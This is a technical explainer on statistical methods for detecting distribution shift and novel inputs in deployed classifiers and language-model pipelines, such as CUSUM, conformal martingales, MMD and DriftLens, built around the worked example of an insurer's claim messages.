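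In the week of the hailstorm, a classifier that learned to label every hail message as new and everything else as old would be right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given 1,000 held-back messages from each week, it would label as new about 100 of the new messages and only 20 of the old ones.

For the scooter fires, the best possible accuracy is 50.5%. A classifier that learned to recognise them perfectly would still find about ten among this week's held-back messages and none among last week's, a split that would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. But it would have to learn the pattern from the other ten scooter-fire messages, among 2,000 messages that also differ in many accidental ways.

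### Testing every week

With a large reference sample, weekly tests at the 5% level are nearly independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. With a single week as the reference, the chance falls to about 63%, but the alarms cluster, because an unusual reference week makes many ordinary weeks look different. Testing all six categories every week produces about 16 false alarms a year instead of two or three. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that guarantees for a fixed sample size do not extend to continuous monitoring.

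Testing less often reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real shifts. Kanneganti and colleagues vary the interval between checks according to recent results. In their experiments, this cut missed detections by around 9% compared with a fixed interval.

The insurer could instead use a stricter threshold of about 0.001 (0.05 divided by 52), which would keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%. But the test's power to detect the scooter fires, already below 20%, would fall to about 1%.

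A better approach is to add up evidence over time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats language model monitoring this way. The monitor updates a running statistic and raises an alarm when the statistic passes a limit, chosen to balance false alarms against detection delay. The classic example is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954.

Suppose the insurer knows from a long record that it receives 200 fire claims in an average week. If xₜ is the number in week t, it can compute

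Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 210)

starting from zero, and raise an alarm when C exceeds 45. The allowance of 10 above the average makes the sum fall back towards zero in ordinary times. Now the scooter fires begin, and the next five weeks bring 214, 223, 209, 231 and 226 fire claims. The sum goes 4, 17, 16, 37, 53, and the alarm comes in the fifth week. None of those weeks would differ significantly from an ordinary week by itself.

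With these settings, the insurer would wait about five weeks on average to detect the scooter fires and more than ten years for a false alarm. This is far better than repeated weekly tests, but it relies on an accurate average. If the true figure is 205 instead of 200, the average wait for a false alarm drops to less than two years. The insurer must also have chosen to count fire claims, and to look for an increase, before the scooter fires began.

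### Betting against exchangeability

Conformal test martingales offer a stronger guarantee against false alarms and don't require a known average. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use them in *Retrain or not retrain* to decide when a model needs retraining. In this method, an imaginary gambler bets that the stream has changed, and larger winnings are stronger evidence that it has.

1. The monitor gives each new message a strangeness score, such as the distance from its embedding to the nearest one in a separate pool of older messages.
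2. It ranks the message against all those scored so far. The conformal p-value is the share with scores at least as high, with ties broken at random, so a very strange message gets a p-value near 0.
3. The gambler starts with £1 and bets on the next p-value before seeing it. One possible bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p. If p is 0.02, the capital grows by 48%, and if p is 0.9, it shrinks by 40%.
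4. The monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches a set limit, such as £100.

The null hypothesis is that the messages are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same messages is equally likely. The p-values are then independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 1.5 − p averages 1 and the bet is fair. *Betting on Moments* (2026) gives the general rule that the gambler may use any function that is never negative and averages 1 over that range, and may choose a new one before each message based on earlier p-values. A process like the gambler's capital, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is called a martingale.

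The guarantee is Ville's inequality, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states formally. For capital Sₙ after n messages, starting from £1,

Pr(Sₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c

If the gambler had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, a plan to stop at that point would leave the gambler with more than £1 on average, since the capital can never fall below zero, and the game would not be fair. With a limit of £100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, even if the insurer checks after every message for decades.

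Vovk and colleagues tested the method on wine data by switching from white wines to red. When the score was just the distance to the nearest known wine, which requires no correct answers, the capital reached 100 after a median of 29 red wines. But in that test every new item came from the new distribution. If scooter fires make up 1% of messages and have p-values near 0.01, the gambler in step 3 gains 49% on each one and typically loses about 4% on every other message, so the capital shrinks. Bets about 6% as large would eventually win, but reaching £100 would take around 32,000 messages, or 16 weeks. The hail claims would be even harder to detect because they aren't individually strange, so the insurer would need a score that depends on the category.

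The method also detects changes more slowly the longer it runs, because the gambler usually loses capital while nothing changes and has to win it back once something does. When Vovk and colleagues simulated data without any change, the median capital after a million observations was about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. They solve this by restarting the game continually. A version of CUSUM takes the largest growth in capital since any earlier point, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth since every earlier point.

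Restarting weakens the guarantee. The chance of ever having a false alarm is no longer small, but the average wait for one is at least c observations. If the insurer sets c at a million and receives 104,000 messages a year, that is almost ten years. The wait varies a lot. In the simulations, a quarter of the false alarms came within 320,000 observations, or about three years for the insurer.

A change can also become harder to detect over time, because new messages join the pool against which the monitor ranks later ones. After a while, the new kind no longer looks unusual. Vovk and colleagues saw the capital stop growing in some runs as the red wines became a "new normal".

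Exchangeability is also a strict condition. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *WATCH* that standard conformal martingales can raise alarms for mild, harmless shifts. Weekly and seasonal patterns break exchangeability too. Vovk and colleagues suggest shuffling the observations within batches. If the insurer shuffles each week's messages, this removes the difference between weekdays and weekends but not the winter increase in water damage. If the score is the hosted model's own confidence, a vendor update can also set off the alarm even when the messages haven't changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises a related difficulty for models that keep adapting during use, because the monitored model then helps produce the scores.

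These methods still require someone to choose the score in advance. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the gambler learn what to bet on. At each step, a classifier learns from past messages to separate those before a suspected change from those after it. The gambler bets that the next message will resemble the later group more than ordinary messages do. To measure what is ordinary, the monitor applies the same classifier to a calibration set, a small sample from before any change. If fₜ(x) is the classifier's output for message x, the return and the running total are

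rₜ = fₜ(xₜ) − average of fₜ over the calibration set

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ)

where λ is the size of the bet. The "1 +" before Mₜ₋₁ puts another £1 into the game at every step, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. The guarantee on the average wait for a false alarm holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, but 30 examples were enough in the experiments.

In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The practical monitor that detected this change fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews, such as whether a review mentioned the atmosphere. A fixed monitor that measured similarity to a text about ambiance was slow to detect the change, even though its designers knew what the change would be.

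Monitors that learned what to look for also beat fixed ones on notes that an AI system for drafting medical records produced around the date of a known update. These were large changes, so the results don't show how quickly the method would detect a small one, such as 20 messages about scooter fires among 2,000. The small calibration set suits a deployer with little history, but it has to represent ordinary messages throughout the monitoring period. If the insurer collects its 30 examples in July, the monitor could mistake the usual burst-pipe claims for a shift every winter.

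## Comparing embeddings of past and present inputs

Counting fire claims helps only if the insurer thought to do it. A two-sample test on embeddings can detect changes that nobody specified beforehand, by checking whether this week's embeddings follow the same distribution as those from the reference sample. The test still detects some changes far more easily than others.

### From messages to an alarm

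The method has six steps:

1. Choose an encoder and keep it fixed.
2. Embed the reference sample and the current window.
3. Reduce the number of dimensions, if the statistic requires it.
4. Compute a statistic, a single number that grows with the difference between the two sets of embeddings.
5. Compare it with a threshold that reflects how much the statistic varies when nothing has changed.
6. After an alarm, find the groups of messages behind it and read some of them.

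The encoder can be small. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) look for people trying to copy a hosted language model by sending it many queries. They embed the queries with bge-small-en-v1.5, a compact encoder that anyone can download. The insurer could run such an encoder on its own computers without the vendor's help.

An embedding usually has several hundred numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference embeddings vary most, and describes each message only by its position along those directions. This saves computing time, and some statistics don't work without it. But PCA may discard the direction that sets a new topic apart if ordinary messages hardly vary along it.

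There are two common ways to set the threshold. One is a permutation test, which shuffles the pooled messages, as in the earlier example with hail counts. Liu and colleagues instead draw many pairs of batches from ordinary traffic, compare the two batches in each pair, and use the 95th percentile of the results. Both methods treat an ordinary window as a random draw from one pool. Real weeks vary more than random draws because of holidays and weather, so an insurer with a long enough history should also check how far whole past weeks lie from the reference sample.

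*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2025) uses clustering for the last step. Its monitor, DriftLens, groups neighbouring embeddings and shows a person the inputs nearest the centre of each group. In one test, a classifier of landscape photographs trained without pictures of the sea received windows in which 20% of the pictures showed the sea. The clustering separated real glaciers from sea views among the pictures the classifier had labelled as glaciers.

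The researchers measured how well this works by purity, the share of inputs that belong to the majority kind (old or new) in their cluster. Purity ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. These scores can overstate how well the method separates old inputs from new ones, because a single cluster containing every input would have a purity of 0.75 if three quarters of the inputs were old. The researchers' windows also contained at least 100 new inputs, and a smaller group, such as 20 messages about scooter fires among 2,000, may not get its own cluster.

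### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar messages are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples. A function called a kernel measures the similarity of two embeddings x and y. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is then

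MMD² = (average similarity of two reference messages) + (average similarity of two current messages) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference message and a current one)

If the two distributions of embeddings are the same, the three averages differ only by chance, and the result is close to zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the true value is zero only if the distributions are identical, so with unlimited data MMD would detect any change in the inputs that alters the distribution of their embeddings.

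The width σ determines how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. If σ is very small, only near-duplicates count, and if it is very large, almost everything does. Many people set σ to the median distance between embeddings. Liu and colleagues average the results for four widths, from half to four times the median, so that the result depends less on any one width.

To illustrate the permutation test, suppose the encoder gives each message a single number. The reference sample is 0, 1 and 2, and the window is 3, 4 and 5. The median distance between pairs of these six points is 2, so σ = 2. Points at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 then have similarities of 0.88, 0.61, 0.32, 0.14 and 0.04.

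The reference sample contains two pairs at distance 1 and one at distance 2, with an average similarity of 0.7905. The window has the same spacing and the same average. The nine pairs with one point from each sample average 0.3760. So

MMD² = 0.7905 + 0.7905 − 2 × 0.3760 = 0.829

If we ignore which sample each point came from, there are 20 ways to choose three of the six points as the "reference sample". Swapping the names of the two groups leaves the statistic unchanged, so these 20 choices are ten splits, each counted twice.

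| Split | MMD² |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and 3, 4, 5 (the real one) | 0.829 |
| 0, 1, 3 and 2, 4, 5 | 0.209 |
| 0, 1, 5 and 2, 3, 4 | 0.101 |
| 0, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 3 | 0.101 |
| 0, 1, 4 and 2, 3, 5 | −0.053 |
| 0, 2, 3 and 1, 4, 5 | −0.053 |
| 0, 2, 5 and 1, 3, 4 | −0.257 |
| 0, 3, 5 and 1, 2, 4 | −0.257 |
| 0, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 5 | −0.308 |
| 0, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 5 | −0.314 |

(An estimate of a squared quantity can be negative here because the formula leaves out each point's similarity to itself. Without that omission, the estimates would be too high on average.)

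The real split has the highest value, but 2 of the 20 relabellings produce it, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With three points on each side, the p-value cannot be lower than this, so a test at the 0.05 level would not raise an alarm even if the window were 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. With four points on each side, there are 70 relabellings, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

With 2,000 messages on each side, there are too many relabellings to try them all, so the monitor tries perhaps 999 random ones. Counting the real arrangement as the thousandth, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. The monitor computes the similarities only once, but the 4,000 pooled messages form about 8 million pairs, and doubling the messages quadruples the number of pairs.

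*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test that handles large samples better. It counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour in the pooled data. For two ordinary weeks of 2,000 messages each, the expected count is about 1,000, and a clearly higher count indicates that the distribution has shifted. In the paper's timing experiments, the test still ran on samples too large for MMD to fit in the graphics processor's memory.

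The test is a poor choice for the scooter fires, though, because it counts only reference points. If those 20 messages resemble one another and nothing in the reference sample, the expected count rises by about 5. By the researchers' formula, chance alone typically changes the count by 16 or more.

### The classifier test and the Fréchet distance

The classifier trained to tell old messages from new ones can also take embeddings as input. In a **classifier two-sample test**, the monitor trains it on half of the messages and uses its accuracy on the other half as the test statistic. With 2,000 held-back messages, half from each week, guessing has a mean accuracy of 50% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so a test at the 0.05 level raises an alarm above about 51.8%. The hailstorm, with an accuracy of 54%, would raise an alarm, but the scooter fires, with 50.5%, usually would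 not.

Hinder and colleagues report that this approach, with many kinds of classifier, is certain to detect drift eventually if it splits the stream at a suitable moment. It also helps with the last step of the pipeline, since the insurer can read the messages that the classifier most confidently labels as new. But the insurer has to train and maintain a second model.

The **Fréchet distance** summarises each set of embeddings by a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Such a curve has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. For a reference sample B and a window W, the distance is

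F = ‖μ_B − μ_W‖² + Tr(Σ_B + Σ_W − 2(Σ_B Σ_W)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension this reduces to (μ_B − μ_W)² + (σ_B − σ_W)², the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. In the example with six points, the means are 1 and 4 and the spreads are equal, so the distance is 9.

DriftLens uses this distance. It fits one curve to the whole window and a separate curve to the inputs the model assigned to each category, so an alarm comes with a list of the categories that moved most. Once the monitor has stored the reference mean and covariance, it doesn't need the reference embeddings again, and Greco and colleagues report that a check never took more than 0.2 seconds.

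The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so it can miss other differences. If half the reference points lie at −1 and half at 1, while the window follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the distance is zero even though the distributions are very different. MMD would detect that difference. Estimating the covariance matrix also takes many messages. DriftLens reduces embeddings from 768 numbers to 150 before fitting the curve for a window, and the insurer's 40 hail claims in an ordinary week could only be enough to fit a curve in fewer than 40 dimensions.

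### How ordinary messages dilute a new topic

Suppose a share e of the window is of a new kind and the rest is like the reference sample. Let A be the average similarity of two ordinary messages, C that of two new ones, and D that of an ordinary message and a new one. Two messages picked from the window are both ordinary with probability (1 − e)², both new with probability e², and otherwise one of each. So

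- the average similarity within the reference sample is A
- the average similarity within the window is (1 − e)²A + 2e(1 − e)D + e²C
- the average similarity across the two is (1 − e)A + eD

Put these into the formula for MMD² and most terms cancel:

MMD² = e²(A + C − 2D)

The expression in brackets is the squared MMD for a window containing only new messages. Messages about scooter fires are 1% of the traffic, so multiplying by e² gives one ten-thousandth of that value.

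For the hailstorm, e is about 8.2%. The reference sample already contains 2% hail claims, so replacing 8.2% of ordinary traffic with hail claims raises their share to 10%. This makes e² about 0.0067. If pure hail traffic and pure scooter traffic were equally far from ordinary messages, the hailstorm's signal would be 67 times as strong as the scooter signal.

A test can detect such a signal only if it is large enough relative to the chance variation. Suppose a window of only hail claims, or only scooter fires, would have a squared MMD of 0.2, and two ordinary weeks typically give values within about 0.00014 of zero. The hailstorm then gives 0.0013, more than nine times the chance variation, and the test detects it easily. The scooter fires give 0.00002, a seventh of the chance variation.

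Even at one ten-thousandth, the difference can be detected with enough messages, because the chance variation in squared MMD is inversely proportional to the number of messages. If the insurer compared 20 weeks of messages with a reference sample of the same size, the variation would fall to 0.000007, and the test would usually detect the scooter fires. A count of fire claims would need only ten weeks, but the insurer would have to know to count them. Halving the share of new messages quadruples the number of messages the test needs in each sample. The same is true of the classifier test, because its possible gain in accuracy is proportional to e, while the chance variation in accuracy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of messages.

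Liu and colleagues tested how dilution affects detection on text. They mixed queries from attempts to copy a model with ordinary queries in windows of 1,500, using 14 pairs of attack and normal traffic. Some attacks used medical questions, and others used passages derived from Wikipedia. MMD detected every window in which the attack supplied at least 25% of the queries, 93.7% of windows at a 10% share, and 59.0% at 5%. By the rule above, detecting a 1% share as reliably as a 5% share would take 25 times as many queries, or 37,500 per window.

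The detector raised false alarms in 0.3% of ordinary windows, rather than the 5% expected from a 95th-percentile threshold. This is probably because the threshold came from comparisons of single pairs of batches, whereas the score for a new window is averaged over 20 reference batches and so varies less. A lower threshold would probably have detected more of the 5% attacks but also raised more false alarms. A rival method, which scores queries by their distance from the centre of normal traffic, detected 70.5% of the 5% attacks but raised false alarms in 14.2% of ordinary windows.

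### What the benchmarks found

Researchers developed many of these tests for simpler data. *DetAIL* (2022), which describes a tool for detecting drift in language, cites a 2021 experiment in which researchers applied standard tests designed for low-dimensional sensor data to text classifiers. It concluded that document embeddings need their own detectors.

DriftLens is one attempt at such a detector. An earlier version of its paper, *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (2024), gives detailed results. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained classifiers on news articles about world affairs, business and sport, then added articles on science and technology to the stream. Each figure below is the share of 500 windows in which the detector raised an alarm.

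| Encoder | Articles per window | MMD, 5% new | MMD, 10% new | DriftLens, 5% new | DriftLens, 10% new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500 | 0% | 15% | 83% | 100% |
| BERT | 1,000 | 0% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| BERT | 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 500 | 0% | 14% | 9% | 98% |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 | 0% | 97% | 47% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

BERT and RoBERTa are language models of similar size and design, and both classified the familiar topics almost perfectly. But when 5% of the 500 articles in each window were about a new topic, DriftLens detected it in 83% of windows with BERT and 9% with RoBERTa. So a deployer can't assume that a window size that works with one encoder will work with another.

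Part of DriftLens's lead may come from the spread term in the Fréchet distance. Suppose that, in one direction, ordinary articles have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a new topic with the same spread lies 1 unit away. If the new topic makes up 5% of the window, the mean moves by 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to the distance. But the standard deviation of the whole window rises from 0.1 to 0.24, which adds almost eight times as much. A new topic is easier to detect when it lies in a direction where ordinary inputs vary little.

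The comparison also favoured DriftLens in other ways. DriftLens had the full training set of 59,480 articles as its reference sample, while MMD had 5,000. MMD also raised no false alarms on these articles, although its threshold should have allowed about 5%. The researchers had filled every ordinary window with equal numbers of articles on each familiar topic, so the windows varied less than real ones. MMD's permutation test, however, allowed for chance variation in the mix of topics. This made the test too strict, so the zeros in the table probably understate what MMD can do. Greco and colleagues say they have not yet tested unbalanced streams, such as the insurer's, which has ten times as many fire claims as hail claims in an ordinary week.

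The 2025 version adds more datasets and gives MMD up to about 14,000 reference examples. It scores each detector by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on ordinary windows and on windows with 5% to 20% new inputs, so a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0. DriftLens averaged 0.82 on the larger datasets and 0.92 on the smaller ones, while MMD averaged 0.57 and 0.69. DriftLens did best in 15 of 17 cases.

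MMD's low averages come partly from false alarms. In the 2024 version, with BERT encoding posts from internet newsgroups, MMD raised false alarms in 17% of ordinary windows of 250 posts, 94% of windows of 500 and 100% of windows of 1,000. On speech recordings, the rate was 85% for windows of 500 recordings and 100% for larger ones. The rate rose with window size, as it would if the test were detecting a real difference.

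The reference sample came from the data used to train the classifier. A model often represents examples it has trained on differently from new ones, even when both come from the same source, so the reference embeddings probably differed from those of new inputs regardless of any shift. DriftLens avoids most of this problem by setting its threshold on data held back from training.

Sodar and Sekseria (2023) seem to have met the same difficulty in *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction*. They compared a reference sample of 15,000 news articles, with no sports stories, to windows of 5,000 articles. When 10% of a window was sports news, MMD gave average p-values of 0.01 or less with both word counts and Doc2Vec, which trains a small network to represent documents. But even with no sports news, the average p-values for MMD were between 0.00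 and 0.08, when they should have been about 0.5. They had fitted both representations to the reference articles. The insurer can avoid this problem by using an encoder that never trained on its messages, and by fitting PCA to messages that it then leaves out of the reference sample.

DriftLens sets its threshold by sampling 10,000 ordinary windows, discarding the largest 1% of their distances and using the largest one left. Discarding 25% instead raised the false alarm rate to 25% on news articles and 32% on a set of photographs. Keeping anywhere between 50 and 250 dimensions after PCA made almost no difference.

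In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) varied the model, the test and the window size together. They trained three image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16) on one collection of aerial photographs and used them on two others. On the harder collection, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%, and ViT-B/16's from 99% to 91%. The researchers took embeddings from each model's second-to-last layer and compared windows of 16, 32 and 64 images with a reference sample from the original collection.

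They ran MMD and three other tests from the Alibi-Detect software library. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests compare one number of the embedding at a time, and least-squares density difference directly estimates the gap between two distributions. Detection generally improved with window size, though the amount depended on the test, the model and the collection. With ResNet-18 on the harder collection, the Cramér–von Mises test had high detection rates even with 16 images, while some other tests needed more images.

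Windows this small can work because every image in them came from the new collection, so no familiar images masked the shift. A drone flying over unfamiliar terrain would also collect only unfamiliar images, but an insurer whose claims include 1% scooter fires would still see mostly familiar ones. The detection rates also cover only shifted windows, so a test that raises too many false alarms would still score well. In the DriftLens experiments, the Cramér–von Mises test raised an alarm in every unshifted window for some combinations of data and model.

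### What the choice of encoder changes

In the DriftLens and aerial experiments, the embeddings came from the model being monitored. Kanneganti and colleagues point out that a client of a hosted model cannot get its embeddings. The insurer can run the same calculations on embeddings from another encoder, but the test then measures change in that encoder's space. The hosted model may treat two messages alike even if the encoder places them far apart.

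In *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, Ginsberg (2023) describes a small classifier of handwritten digits that stayed close to 100% accurate when the corners of the pictures were blacked out, probably because the digits are in the middle. The black corners could still easily change the embeddings from an encoder that represented the whole picture.

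Harmless changes of this kind often affect every input, so unchanged inputs don't dilute their signal. Suppose the insurer's app starts adding "Sent from my phone" to each message. This might shift the embeddings only slightly, giving a squared MMD of 0.002, a hundredth of the value assumed above for pure scooter traffic. But that is still a hundred times the value for real traffic with 1% scooter fires, so the insurer would get an alarm about the footer but miss the fires. Removing signatures and standard phrases before embedding the messages would prevent the alarm.

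The choice of encoder can even change which of two streams appears to have changed more. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared how much human writing and text from language models drifted over time. Human writing drifted more in most matched pairs when measured with an encoder designed to capture the meaning of sentences, but in only about a quarter of pairs when measured with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight. Swapping one sentence encoder for another did not reverse the result, so the kind of encoder mattered more here than the specific model. Still, the gap between BERT and RoBERTa shows that similar encoders can differ in how easily they reveal a small change.

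The insurer could run both a sentence encoder and a word-based one. An alarm from only the word-based test would suggest that people are writing about familiar things in new words. However, each additional test adds false alarms, and neither test will detect a difference in meaning that both encoders miss.

Changing the encoder makes the stored reference embeddings useless. The two encoders in the study of human and machine writing produce 384 and 1,024 numbers per text, so their embeddings can't be compared. Two versions of one encoder may produce lists of the same length, which is more dangerous because the calculation still runs. If the new version rotates the whole space, the distances between messages embedded with it stay the same, but the distances between old and new embeddings no longer measure how much the messages differ. The monitor then reports a large shift even though the messages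 haven't changed.

The insurer must therefore embed the reference messages again with the new encoder, refit any PCA and recalculate the threshold. Greco and colleagues prescribe the same reset for DriftLens after someone retrains the monitored model. The insurer can embed the messages again only if it has kept their text. If it stored only embeddings, or only a mean and covariance to protect customers' privacy, it has to collect a new reference sample and can't compare messages from before the update with those from after it.

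A downloaded encoder changes only when the insurer replaces it, but the provider of a hosted encoder may update it without notice. The insurer can embed the same 20 messages every week to detect such changes. If the embeddings change by more than rounding error, the insurer should check the encoder before interpreting an alarm.

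## Why new kinds of input can go unnoticed

With enough messages, a test on embeddings can detect even a small change in the input if that change affects the embeddings. But a new kind of message may barely affect them, because a model can represent it almost exactly like a familiar one.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) defines an input as semantically novel if y ∉ Y_in, where y is its correct label and Y_in is the set of labels in the training data. The insurer's general-purpose model never trained on a fixed list of claim types, so the six categories in its instructions serve as Y_in. Whether scooter fires are novel then depends partly on the insurer. They are novel if the claims department decides that they need their own category, perhaps because the battery's maker may have to pay, but they are just unusual fire claims if the department is content to call them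 fires.

Other kinds of input are easy to mistake for novel ones:

- A change of style, such as the switch to dictated messages, leaves the correct label alone.
- A rare but familiar input has a label on the list. The insurer may get one claim a year for a fire started by lightning, but it is a fire claim.
- A hard input also has a label on the list, but it is difficult to choose. If a customer skids on ice into a neighbour's wall, the claim could be collision or liability.

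Researchers call novelty "near" when the new inputs resemble familiar ones and "far" when they don't. A scooter fire is near, and a job application sent to the claims address is far. Researchers draw the boundary in different places. With the same familiar images, *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) counts the photograph collection OpenImage-O as far and therefore easy to detect, while *Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026) counts it as near.

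### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each input a novelty score. The usual measure of its quality is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random new input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two new ones score 0.4 and 0.9. The new input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

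AUROC doesn't depend on how common new inputs are, so it is a poor guide to how much work a detector will create. If the scores of familiar and new messages follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold lets 95% of ordinary messages pass, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would flag about 11 of the 20 scooter fires each week, along with 99 ordinary messages. With an AUROC of 0.537, it would flag about one of the fires.

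Many papers also report the share of new inputs that such a threshold fails to flag. They call it FPR@95 because they count an accepted new input as a false positive, though "miss rate" is a clearer name.

### Features that separate only the known classes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a model trained to sort inputs into known classes is the wrong tool for finding new ones. Their argument runs as follows:

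1. Training a classifier strengthens the features that help to separate the classes on its list. It gives the classifier no incentive to learn others.
2. A new kind of input may differ from the known classes only in features that the classifier never learned.
3. The classifier then represents the new input much like a known one. No score calculated from that representation can separate them, and the output probabilities can't either, because the model calculates them from the same representation.
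4. Even if some learned features do differ, most don't, and the familiar data can't show which ones will matter.
5. The output probabilities express doubt about which known label fits. A familiar input can leave a lot of doubt, and a new one can leave none.

For example, a model that separates cars from trucks may never learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck.

To test premises 2 and 3, Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then scored photographs of dogs by Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', presumably because the features that distinguish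 cats from trucks also distinguish dogs from trucks.

Three classes are very few, so the researchers also studied four models trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each model they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and new images. This gave the oracle an advantage over any real detector, which has no examples of the new kind beforehand, but it still made mistakes on the harder collections. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That claim is a little too strong, because the oracle is limited to a flat boundary and a curved one might do better.

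For premise 4, they gave the Mahalanobis method an unfair advantage by running PCA on familiar and new images together and keeping whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of new images made detection worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them without knowing which new images to expect. Similarly, the directions that distinguish scooter fires may be useless to the insurer for detecting the next new kind of claim.

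The models were much less certain about familiar photographs that showed objects from several of their 1,000 categories than about other familiar photographs. Scores based on uncertainty separated these photographs from truly new images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The models were also as confident about pictures of striped patterns, which belonged to none of the categories, as they were about familiar images. Using the model's highest probability as the score missed an average of 66.5% of new images across 14 models and three collections of such images.

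A monitor of token probabilities could make both mistakes at the insurer. It would flag the customer who skidded into a wall and miss a scooter fire that the model labels "fire" with 97% probability.

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Uncertainty scores missed at least 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs from one based on Wikipedia questions. The caption result is weaker evidence than it looks because those pairs use the same three labels as BART's training data. They are familiar content in a new form, so BART's confidence may have been justified.

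Some methods estimate uncertainty about the model's parameters, for example by comparing several separately trained copies. This uncertainty shrinks as the model is trained on more familiar data, whether or not new kinds of input exist. In a test with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of new kinds of input got worse as the training set grew.

The first premise describes a tendency, and large models seem to be exceptions. When a training set has many classes, a model needs many features to separate them, and some of those features will also separate new kinds of input from familiar ones. Broader training helped, but the largest model in the study, which had first trained on images from across the internet, still missed 45% to 56% of the new images in the hardest collection. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet missed 77% to 82%.

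### Domain feature collapse

A classifier trained on a narrow range of data can fail to notice even inputs that are very different from that data. Yang and colleagues explain this by splitting an input x into class features x_y, which determine its label, and domain features x_d, which all the training data share. In a collection of chest X-rays, being an X-ray is a domain feature. A classifier can discard it because it doesn't help distinguish one disease from another.

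Their theorem uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much a reveals about b and is zero if it reveals nothing. Let z be the model's representation of the input. The theorem assumes that training minimises

I(x; z) − βI(z; y)

so that z retains as little as possible about the input while still predicting the label (β sets the balance). If x_d is independent of x_y, removing x_d from the representation lowers the first term and leaves the second unchanged. At the minimum, therefore, I(x_d; z) = 0, and the representation no longer indicates whether the input is an X-ray at all.

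Real training rarely compresses that far, as the researchers acknowledge, and their results suggest partial collapse. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to classify images of colon tissue, then tested it on eight unrelated collections. When they used the model's highest probability as the score, they missed 53% of the unrelated images on average, and 38% of the handwritten digits. When they instead used the Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the same model's features, they missed only 12.5%, so the features must have kept much of the information about the domain.

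An encoder with broad training fails in the opposite way. The researchers used DINOv2, an image encoder trained on a wide variety of pictures, without changing it, and scored each image by its distance to its nearest neighbours in the training set. They tested ten narrow datasets, holding back a third of each dataset's classes to serve as new ones. On average, the miss rate was 0.9% for images from other domains and 79.7% for new classes from the same domain. With satellite photographs, for example, the method detected almost all images from other domains but missed 69% of those showing new land types.

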